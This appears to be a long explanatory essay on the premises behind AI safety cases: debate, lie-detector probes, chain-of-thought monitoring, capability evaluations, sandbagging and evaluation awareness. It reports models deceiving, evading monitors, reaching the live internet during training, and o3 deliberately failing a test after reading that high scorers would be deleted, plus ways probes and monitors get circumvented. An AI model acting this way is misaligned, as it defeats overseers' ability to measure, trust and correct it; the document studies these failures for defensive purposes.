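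Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater with a correct answer can still often choose among several true arguments, and that its choice affects what the judge comes to believe about other matters. They study a mathematical model of debate in which a debater reports a probability at each step and the rules tolerate small errors. A debater can shade every report slightly upward or downward to convey a hidden message and still win. Each report conveys very little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for errors that persist over several rounds limits this but doesn't prevent it. The reward for winning doesn't favour such messages, so this pressure is strategic and arises only if the debater has some further aim.

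Buhl and colleagues propose to keep the system honest in deployment by continuing to train it. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the results. A model that planned to behave well only during training would then have no later period in which to misbehave. This works only if the debates still reward correct answers and the model tries to win them. Buhl and colleagues therefore need evidence that the model isn't holding back strategies or colluding with its opponent, and they don't yet know how to get it.

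Retraining happens only after a mistake, so the system has to be used where a few mistakes do little harm. In the sketch, one copy of the system only answers researchers' questions. Another does research in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper before the developers reset it. They use the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If each debate had a 20% chance of wrongly passing a flawed paper, five independent debates would all pass it about 0.03% of the time. But if the paper exploits a weakness that the judge has in every debate, all five would wrongly pass it.

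The error rate doesn't measure how much harm the errors could do. Suppose the agent takes 20,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of them, or twenty, are bad. If they are random slips, they might only waste time, but if a hostile model picked them, they could add up to sabotage. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible result, and ask that the setting be safe even then.

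Developers can make that premise false themselves by giving the agent internet access. An agent with access is more useful than one in an offline data centre, and a good record offline makes it tempting to grant it. But with internet access a single bad action might do great harm, and the record is evidence about a setting where even twenty could do little. For such settings the sketch would need a guarantee that the model isn't faking good behaviour, which its authors expect to be much harder to defend.

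## What does interpretability assume about a model's internals?

Developers could more easily guarantee that a model isn't faking good behaviour if they understood what it was computing. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer until the last layer produces the next word. Developers can record every activation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

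### Probes and features

A probe tests a model's activations for a single property. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a probe to detect lies. Their examples came from DolusChat, a data set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, an internal log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

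They ran 5% of the examples through a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations in the middle layer at the end of each answer. They then looked for weights w and a constant b that made

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

high for the deceptive answers and low for the truthful ones. Here a is the list of activations, and w · a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe flags an answer when this probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold that flagged almost no honest answers, it caught about 35% of lies. With one that flagged a quarter of the honest answers, it caught 99.8%.

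Feature-finding methods don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns a large collection of directions and approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once. Researchers then read the texts in which a direction is strongly active and give it a name, such as "apology" or "legal language". It isn't clear that this improves lie detection, since the detector Cundy and Gleave built from a sparse autoencoder generally did worse than the plain probe.

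Developers use a probe to support a narrow conclusion, such as that the model isn't lying in a particular answer. Feature-finding could in principle support a much broader one, that nothing in the model produces deception. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has expressed a similarly broad hope that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

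Both conclusions need the following premises.

| Premise | What gains if it is false | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the relevant concept in a readable form | Usually nothing; a developer who adopts a more efficient but less readable design | None or selection |
| The tool reads that concept and not a correlate | Nothing in a single check; a model that the tool misreads, if the result affects training or release | None, selection or training |
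| The tool covers everything that matters | Nothing in a single check; a model whose faults lie outside the tool's coverage, if the result affects training or release | None, selection or training |
| A detector built on staged examples works on real ones | Nothing, if the data merely differ; a developer who weakens the detector to get fewer false alarms | None or selection |
| Nothing has shaped the internals to look harmless | A policy in training against the tool; a model that understands the tool | Training, possibly strategic |

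### One probe, three uses

The premise about correlates shows that what developers do with the result matters a lot. Suppose most of the lies in a probe's training examples contain a flat denial, and the probe has learned to respond to denials. It catches the nine lies in ten that contain one and misses the rest.

If a developer runs the probe once, on a finished model, nothing gains from the flaw. The probe will miss about 10% of the model's lies if they resemble the examples, and the developer can plan for that. (A model that knew about the probe might choose its words accordingly, but it would have had no practice.)

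Now suppose the developer has twenty versions of the model, all deceptive, and discards any that the probe flags too often. Any version the developer keeps is likely to be one that lies without flat denials. Discarding the others puts selection pressure on the premise, even though it changes neither the probe nor the models.

Training puts pressure on the probe when the probe's output affects the reward. Suppose that before RLHF, 90% of a model's answers are truthful, 9% are lies that the probe catches, and 1% are lies that it misses. A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, a caught lie gets −1, and a missed lie gets 2 because it pleases a rater who doesn't know better. By the tilt formula for RLHF, the best policy tells undetected lies about 8% of the time when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.5, 62% of the time when β is 0.2, and over 99% of the time when β is 0.1. The probe would still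 catch nine in ten of the lies that the model told before training. If the probe had missed only one in a hundred of those lies, the rate of undetected lies at β = 0.2 would be 14% instead of 62%.

In practice, the three uses overlap. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system for reinforcement learning runs that begins with activation probes. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and actions, and other AI agents investigate the full record before alerting a person. In September 2026 the system flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes. Such a system can monitor a training run without influencing the reward. But if developers respond to an alarm by reverting to an earlier version that raised none, they begin to select for models that don't trigger the probes.

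### Training with a lie detector

The rewards in the example above come from Cundy and Gleave, who studied whether a lie detector makes a model honest or only better at lying. Their method, SOLiD, assumes that a company has many cheap raters, who prefer a plausible lie to the truth, and a few expensive ones, who recognize lies. The detector sends suspicious answers to the expensive raters. The company then trains the model on all the raters' comparisons, using RLHF or DPO.

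Under these rewards, if the detector catches 70% of lies, a policy that lies at random earns an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 per lie, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Lying at random would earn more than telling the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. Yet when the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, the policies that Cundy and Gleave trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of their answers, having learned to tell the lies that the detector missed.

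| Training method | Lies the detector catches before training | KL penalty | Lies among the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | default | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | default | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 68% | weak | about 90%, nearly all undetected |
| Reinforcement learning | about 68% | strong | close to zero |
| DPO | 82% | default | 15% |

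DPO produced more honest models because it trains on pairs of answers that have already been written. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each question and gets a score for each, so it can learn which lies succeed. With DPO, it mostly learns how often the raters favoured lies overall. At a detection rate of 82%, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that lies win about 23% of the comparisons, and the DPO policy lied somewhat less often than that. The paper puts the chance that a detected lie beats the truth at 5%, but the rewards it states imply 12%.

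A stronger reward model, trained with access to the true rewards, generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, presumably because it reproduced the detector's blind spots more accurately.

The detector read the activations of the original model, which stayed fixed, so these policies could influence the result only through the text they wrote, not by changing their own internals. Cundy and Gleave had noticed that the detector relied partly on phrasing. The experiment therefore shows training pushing against the premise that the tool detects the concept rather than a correlate, but it hardly tests the premise about the internals.

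Most of the deceptive policies' lies scored just below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught many of them while raising more false alarms. The researchers recommend detection rates above 90%, a strong KL penalty, methods like DPO that limit exploration, and a separate monitor kept out of training to check for this kind of adaptation.

Larger models could make the problem better or worse. Their activations separate lies from truth more clearly, but a larger reward model can also learn more about the raters' weaknesses, and a larger policy may exploit it better. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). With detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, undetected deception fell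 as the models grew. At the highest detection rate, 99%, it fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

This trend is favourable, but lies that the detector missed still made up 14% of what the trained model wrote, which is high given that the detector missed 1% of the lies in the data used for training. As with reward models, accuracy on ordinary examples was a poor guide to accuracy on the answers that training selected.

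The same researchers also tested detectors on data unlike their training examples. Set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of Llama's honest answers, while detectors trained on two other data sets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. A detector trained on text from other models also worked badly on a model's own answers, flagging more than half of the truthful answers from a model with 8 billion parameters.

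Nothing benefited from these false alarms, and the transferred detectors missed no more deception than the matched one. But false alarms cost money, and a developer can eliminate most of them by raising the threshold, which also lowers the detection rate. In the earlier experiments, detection rates below about 70% produced policies that lied most of the time. A mismatch that optimization did not cause would then lead the developer to create the conditions for training to exploit another mismatch.

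Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that DolusChat is somewhat contrived. The evidence of a lie always appears in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text would outperform a probe. They also did not test models that reason in writing before they answer.

### Rewarding the activations

Probes are attractive as a training signal because they are cheap. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which probes supply the reward for correcting a model's hallucinations. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to judge the answers would have cost an estimated $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. The probes also judged corrections much better than the model itself did when it read them as text. Given these savings, developers will probably keep using interpretability tools in training, whatever the effect on monitoring.

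*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects of penalizing a probe's score, which depend on how developers apply the penalty. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and the probe gives the answer a score of 0.9. The penalty lowers the reward, so training makes answers like this less likely. If the developers also let the training algorithm adjust the activations to reduce the score directly, the same cheating answer may later score 0.3. The model could still cheat, but the probe would no longer detect it.

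Fel and his co-authors ran experiments at the interpretability company Goodfire on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The original probe stayed largely reliable when its score affected only the reward. Its accuracy fell substantially when training could also adjust the activations through the score, even in runs where the model cheated less. A new probe, fitted to the trained model, could recover the concept in most settings. Fel and his co-authors prefer to call such changes "circumvention" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to hide, whereas the training algorithm only makes changes that reduce the penalty.

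Fitting a new probe requires fresh, correctly labeled examples, so it relies on staged examples resembling real ones instead of on the premise about the internals. Another option is to read the policy's text with a frozen copy of the starting model. Fel and colleagues found that, at the same level of usefulness, this produced less harmful output than probes they kept updating, and left the trained policy easier to monitor. Training can't change the frozen copy, but the policy can still learn wording that the copy misjudges, as Cundy and Gleave's policies did.

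Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report a less reassuring result in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training, even when the monitor affected only the reward. They used a 4-billion-parameter model, and nobody has shown which result holds for the largest models.

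### Reading the chain of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another language model can read this text without a probe, and companies already monitor it on a large scale. This monitoring relies on nearly the same premises as probing. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes a safety case in which developers would show that the model can't do anything dangerous without writing down its reasoning, and that a monitor would detect any danger that the written reasoning makes possible.

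Until recently, most of the evidence was favourable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chains of thought grew shorter during training and monitorability fell. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a monitorability tax.

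Models also seemed unable to disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests from March 2026 in which a model had to follow an instruction about its chain of thought, such as keeping the word "chromosome" out of it while answering a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its chain of thought was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word, noted its mistake and then used the word four more times.

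OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, better able to control its chain of thought, and less likely to write incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Forkast, a trade news site, puts controllability at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, though these figures may not be comparable with the March results.

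OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors. The tests therefore show that Astra could exert strategic pressure, but not that it does so when uninstructed. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk mostly concerns tasks needing little reasoning. But Astra's chain of thought was also less revealing in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, which didn't tell it to evade monitors, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

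Hiding a model's chain of thought from graders protects it from training pressure. OpenAI says that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, in reinforcement learning guidelines published on September 29 and summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a grader can see the reasoning and takes off points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model can keep those points by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down, and training reinforces whichever it does. A grader that sees only the work can't take off points for a written plan.

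This protects the premise that nothing has shaped the internals to look harmless, but not completely. Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that penalties from a monitor that sees only the final output may also make reasoning less revealing. Graders also accidentally saw the chain of thought in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI concluded that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed.

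Monitoring a chain of thought assumes that the model does its dangerous reasoning in readable form, and hiding the chain of thought from graders does nothing to ensure this. A model that can solve a task without intermediate steps doesn't need to write them, and the number of such tasks grows as models improve. Readability can therefore decline even if training doesn't reward the decline. Developers can also reduce it through a model's design. Astra reportedly passes activations through the same layers several times before writing the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that their main fear was that other companies would copy and extend this technique until reasoning became completely opaque. A developer who did so would gain a more efficient model, but its monitors might keep reporting no problems because they could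 no longer read the reasoning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought confused reporting about Astra might start "a race into unmonitorability" and said he wanted to prevent one. According to TNW (2026), people on both sides of the dispute were among the roughly forty researchers who wrote a July 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitorability a new and fragile opportunity.

Companies have since begun to base decisions on monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that models need a safety review to advance to the next stage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a proposed industry standard that would require developers to show they can reliably monitor models beyond a first capability threshold before building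 them.

Such a rule gives companies a reason to preserve readable reasoning. It also puts selection pressure on the evaluations, because developers who compare several versions of a model will prefer one that writes down its misbehaviour in staged tests. This selection helps if the chosen version does so equally often in real use, but a version that does so only in situations resembling the tests would score just as well.

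### Nanda's argument

Many people regard interpretability as the most promising way to catch a deceptive AI system, because such a system could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal processes. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument. He now thinks it requires a level of rigour from behavioural tests that interpretability can't provide either (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025).

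Nanda's reasons for pessimism apply even to a model that can't disguise its thoughts, so they don't depend on the dispute about whether models will resist their overseers. Current tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check their interpretations against. Networks also store many concepts in overlapping sets of activations, which makes the concepts hard to separate. Above all, it is hard to show that deception is absent, because a researcher who finds none may have missed it. These are problems for the premises about correlates and coverage even before optimization pushes against either one.

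A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that researchers could get around incomplete coverage if they understood 99.9% of a model, by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they address. Nanda doubted that 99.9% would be enough, because many pieces that make sense individually might still combine into something unexpected, and a superintelligence might be able to hide something in the remainder.

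Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Even a simple statistical test of a detector at that level would require about 3,000 independent cases of real deception. The detector would have to catch every one for developers to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Developers have staged examples instead, and the experiments on transfer show how much a change of data can matter.

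Nanda still recommends interpretability as part of a portfolio of methods, because its errors may differ from those of the others. As with repeated debates, a second check adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also called himself a convert to probes, a simple tool. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's move away from complete reverse-engineering and toward methods the team can test on current models.

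One commenter on his post expected chain-of-thought monitoring to fail for the models that most need it, because those models would be able to reason in a form people can't read. Another observed that companies train a chatbot's outputs intensively to appear friendly but put less of this pressure on its internals. In real products, the internals might therefore be more trustworthy relative to the outputs than they are in laboratory experiments. That advantage would shrink if developers started training against the internals too.

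Outside researchers are starting to examine some of these premises at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations in November 2026. Goodfire will analyse model internals. Apollo Research will spend four months on claims including "Training did not incentivize subversion" and "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". It will publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

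## When does a low score on a dangerous-capability test mean low capability?

A developer who can't tell whether a model would do harm can still test whether it could. If the model can't help anyone make a weapon or break into a network, any harmful tendencies matter much less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability, according to Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The companies use tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

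Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable to the public with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. If the model had in fact reached CB-2, Anthropic gave the public a more dangerous model than it believed.

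### From a score to a decision

Joshua Clymer sets out the reasoning behind such tests in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. He defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on how much harm particular models will do, by some measure, in a particular setting. It typically has four steps:

1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
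2. Construct a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. For backdoors, researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to insert one without a monitor noticing.
3. Elicit the model's ability, using prompts, tools or fine-tuning to get the best performance it can give.
4. Extrapolate from the results on the proxy task to a limit on the risk metric.

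Suppose a model fails all 200 proxy tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of the opportunities it would have to insert a backdoor in real use, the developer can be 95% confident that it would succeed less than 1.5% of the time. With 1,000 opportunities a month, that still allows for up to about 15 backdoors a month. Even failure on every task therefore supports release only if the developer could tolerate that many.

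Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. The first, *human-bounding* elicitation, estimates an upper limit on what people could get the model to do. A red team stands in for future misusers. He imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. They would not outdo everyone who works on open models, so if a developer publishes a model's weights, later tools and training methods may make the model far more dangerous than it was in the test. A developer who keeps the weights private can repeat the test as methods improve.

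*Generalization-bounding* elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do if real use brings out behaviour that the tests didn't. The developer tests a version of the model that is at least as dangerous, such as one fine-tuned to do its best at the harmful task. If that version fails, the developer infers that the original would fail too, even if the original was holding back.

The inference from a low score to low capability needs these premises:

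| Premise | What gains if it is false | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy task tracks the real danger | Nothing | None |
| Testers bring out as much ability as later users will | Usually nothing; a developer who saves effort and gets a lower score | None or selection |
| The model tries | A model that wants to be released or left unchanged; a policy that hides an ability when training penalizes showing it | Strategic or training |
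| The model behaves alike in tests and in use | A model that behaves well when it recognizes a test; a version that passes only staged tests | Training, selection or strategic |
| The score reflects the task and not a shortcut | A policy that earns reward by passing checks | Training |
| The developer wants the true answer | A developer who would otherwise have to delay a release or add safeguards | Selection |

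### Novices in a laboratory

Written biology questions are an easy but indirect way to test whether a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported a randomized trial of 153 novices that measured this kind of help directly in the laboratory. Among the novices who worked with language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who worked without them.

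These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of working without a model to about 6 points in favour of working with one. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good score on written questions as a measure of how much a model helps at the bench, where a novice also has to handle cells and liquids correctly and notice when something goes wrong.

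Training doesn't reward or widen the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work, which comes from biology and people's manual skill. A test may also understate how much a model helps, if it leaves out some kind of help that matters in practice. Either way, developers can improve the test as scientists improve any poor measure, by running larger trials with newer models and tasks closer to the real one.

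Anthropic has used experts instead of novices to test for the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 commentary on the system card, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on demanding scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Time saved and feasibility are both proxies for the same danger, but here time saved suggests more danger than feasibility does.

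### Testers and later users

Testers have limited time, and more attempts alone can change a result. If a model succeeds at a task on 1% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while a user who tries 300 times has a 95% chance.

Outside testers also have to get past a developer's safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected testing of Claude Fable 5. Most testers used the API, where requests that triggered the safety filters were refused. They could either score a refused task as a failure or have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it, and neither result measures what Fable 5 can do. They could not test the less restricted Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

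Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes such a test, in which a variant with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

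Clymer explains that helpful-only training can remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance will show up on many training tasks. But a model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tests may never do so during this training, so the training may not fix the problem. He also warns that models may underperform for a less sinister reason, because they imitate people. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so a model that copied human working habits might do worse than it could.

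Testers who lack skill or time can miss a capability the model has. Most of this error doesn't come from optimization, because training doesn't reward the model for the testers' limitations. But a developer who wants a low score has less reason to pay for another month of elicitation, which puts some selection pressure on the premise that a low score means low capability.

### A model that holds back

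Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, undermines the premise that the model is trying. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts that in 2024, van der Weij and co-authors showed that frontier models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a later experiment in which researchers asked models to hit particular scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Several closed models sandbagged markedly, and models that followed instructions better were more susceptible.

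In both experiments the models underperformed because someone told them to, which shows that they can underperform but not that they are inclined to. A 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which O'Brien describes, comes closer to the strategic case. OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test that included a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. However, the researchers had supplied the motive, and real tests don't usually include such a note.

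A model might also score low because of a motive that nobody gave it. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report gives two possibilities, according to Sweta Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would lower its score on a test of deception. Or it might be misaligned and underperform to get deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The reluctant model would be as safe as its low score suggests only as long as nobody overcame its reluctance.

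Psychologists have a test for faked memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries it on language models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 questions right out of 100. A score of 12 or lower would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 tests, so it suggests that the person recognizes the right answers and avoids them. But when researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain positions in the list instead of avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up study of option order, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters put 58% of its answers on options E and F. A model that picks by position will score about as well as one that guesses, so this test would not detect that it is underperforming on purpose.

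Clymer describes a dilemma for a model that sandbags. If it does badly on only a few tasks, its scores will form an odd pattern, since models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones. If it does badly on many tasks, a whole company of engineers will be trying to improve it. The dilemma is weakest for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own activations to fool a probe. Clymer wrote that models of the time were probably not capable of targeted sandbagging, but the o3 result makes that less reassuring.

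### Auditing games

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging models while a red team tried to deceive them. The red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some of the tests. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

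A blue team of about the same size then had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes to their activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Guessing by coin toss would have got 2.5 right on average. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the blue team got two right.

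Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But it sometimes raised an honest model's score too, so the blue team still made false accusations. These mistakes matter less for a release decision, because a developer who wants an upper limit on what a model can do needs the score after training, and doesn't need to know whether the lower score came from sandbagging or from lack of practice.

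The remedy didn't remove the sandbagging when the demonstrations came from other tests, on which the models had not underperformed. Clymer had anticipated this problem. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the rest. If the model sandbags on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with its own copies, there is an even chance that this task is among the five tests. Training on the other five may then leave the model's behaviour on it unchanged.

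Taylor and colleagues also point out that the red team trained its models directly to underperform. Such models may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags without being trained to. But a model that has to reason about sandbagging first might reveal it in its chain of thought, and the red team's models didn't need to reason this way. The experiment had only one blue team and ten models, counting those from a trial game, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

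Their paper mentions another cause of the problem, one that involves no strategy. Developers sometimes train a model to lose a dangerous ability. If the training signal depends only on whether the model displays the ability, it rewards hiding the ability as much as losing it. A low score afterwards would reflect training pressure against the premise that the model tries its best on the test, even if the model had never formed any plan about tests.

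### Recovering ability with a weak supervisor

A correct demonstration requires somebody who knows the answer, so for tasks beyond their own ability, developers may have only a supervisor weaker than the model. Ryd and co-authors at the MATS research program, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic studied this problem in 2026, and The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models ...* reports their results.

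The red team started with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and produced a version that could give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time. The red team knew exactly how the blue team would train the model and could prepare. The blue team had ten verified answers and a weaker model as supervisor, either GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming contests.

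| Blue team's training | Share of true ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the answers of GPT-4o-mini | 85% to 94% |
| Imitating the answers of Llama 3.1 8B | 40% on mathematics |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning only | almost nothing on mathematics |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |
| The same with Llama 3.1 8B, when the model could tell training from deployment | 36% on mathematics, 60% on science |

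Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed. When a weak supervisor judged its answers, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, as policies do against a weak reward model. When training used only the ten verified answers, the model never tried the correct approaches, so there was nothing to reinforce (exploration hacking). Training it by imitation first broke its habit of answering wrongly, so it gave some correct answers that reinforcement learning could build on.

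These results are encouraging, given that the supervisors were much weaker than the model. But as the last row shows, they depend on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. A model that can tell the difference can answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and go back to wrong answers afterwards. In some runs, imitation at first reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then partly brought it back. The tasks were also short, and a long programming or research job would give a model many more opportunities to insert an error that looks like an honest mistake.

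Developers who use training to elicit capabilities therefore depend much less on the assumption that the model performed as well as it could on the test, but more on the assumption that it couldn't tell the test, or the training, from real use.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can lead a model to sandbag on tests of ability and to behave better than it otherwise would on tests of inclination. O'Brien notes that as models reach top scores on many capability benchmarks, developers rely more on showing that a model wouldn't use its capabilities.

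Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The rate at which models mention being tested can therefore fall even as they get better at recognizing tests.

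Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, show more suspicion of being tested than its other recent models. They were released in November 2026 and share one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, this suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also examined the model's internals in transcripts from its behavioural audit, looking for test awareness that the model did not state. In 43% of the transcripts, it found evidence linking test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

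In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema objects that the system card hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Developers need that estimate because a model that recognizes every test but behaves the same anyway would leave the premise intact. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude encourages it to behave the same whether or not it is being tested.

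Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 2.8%. If the next version recognizes 95% of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5%. The developer will see an improvement, but both versions will misbehave 10% of the time in real use, where neither suspects a test.

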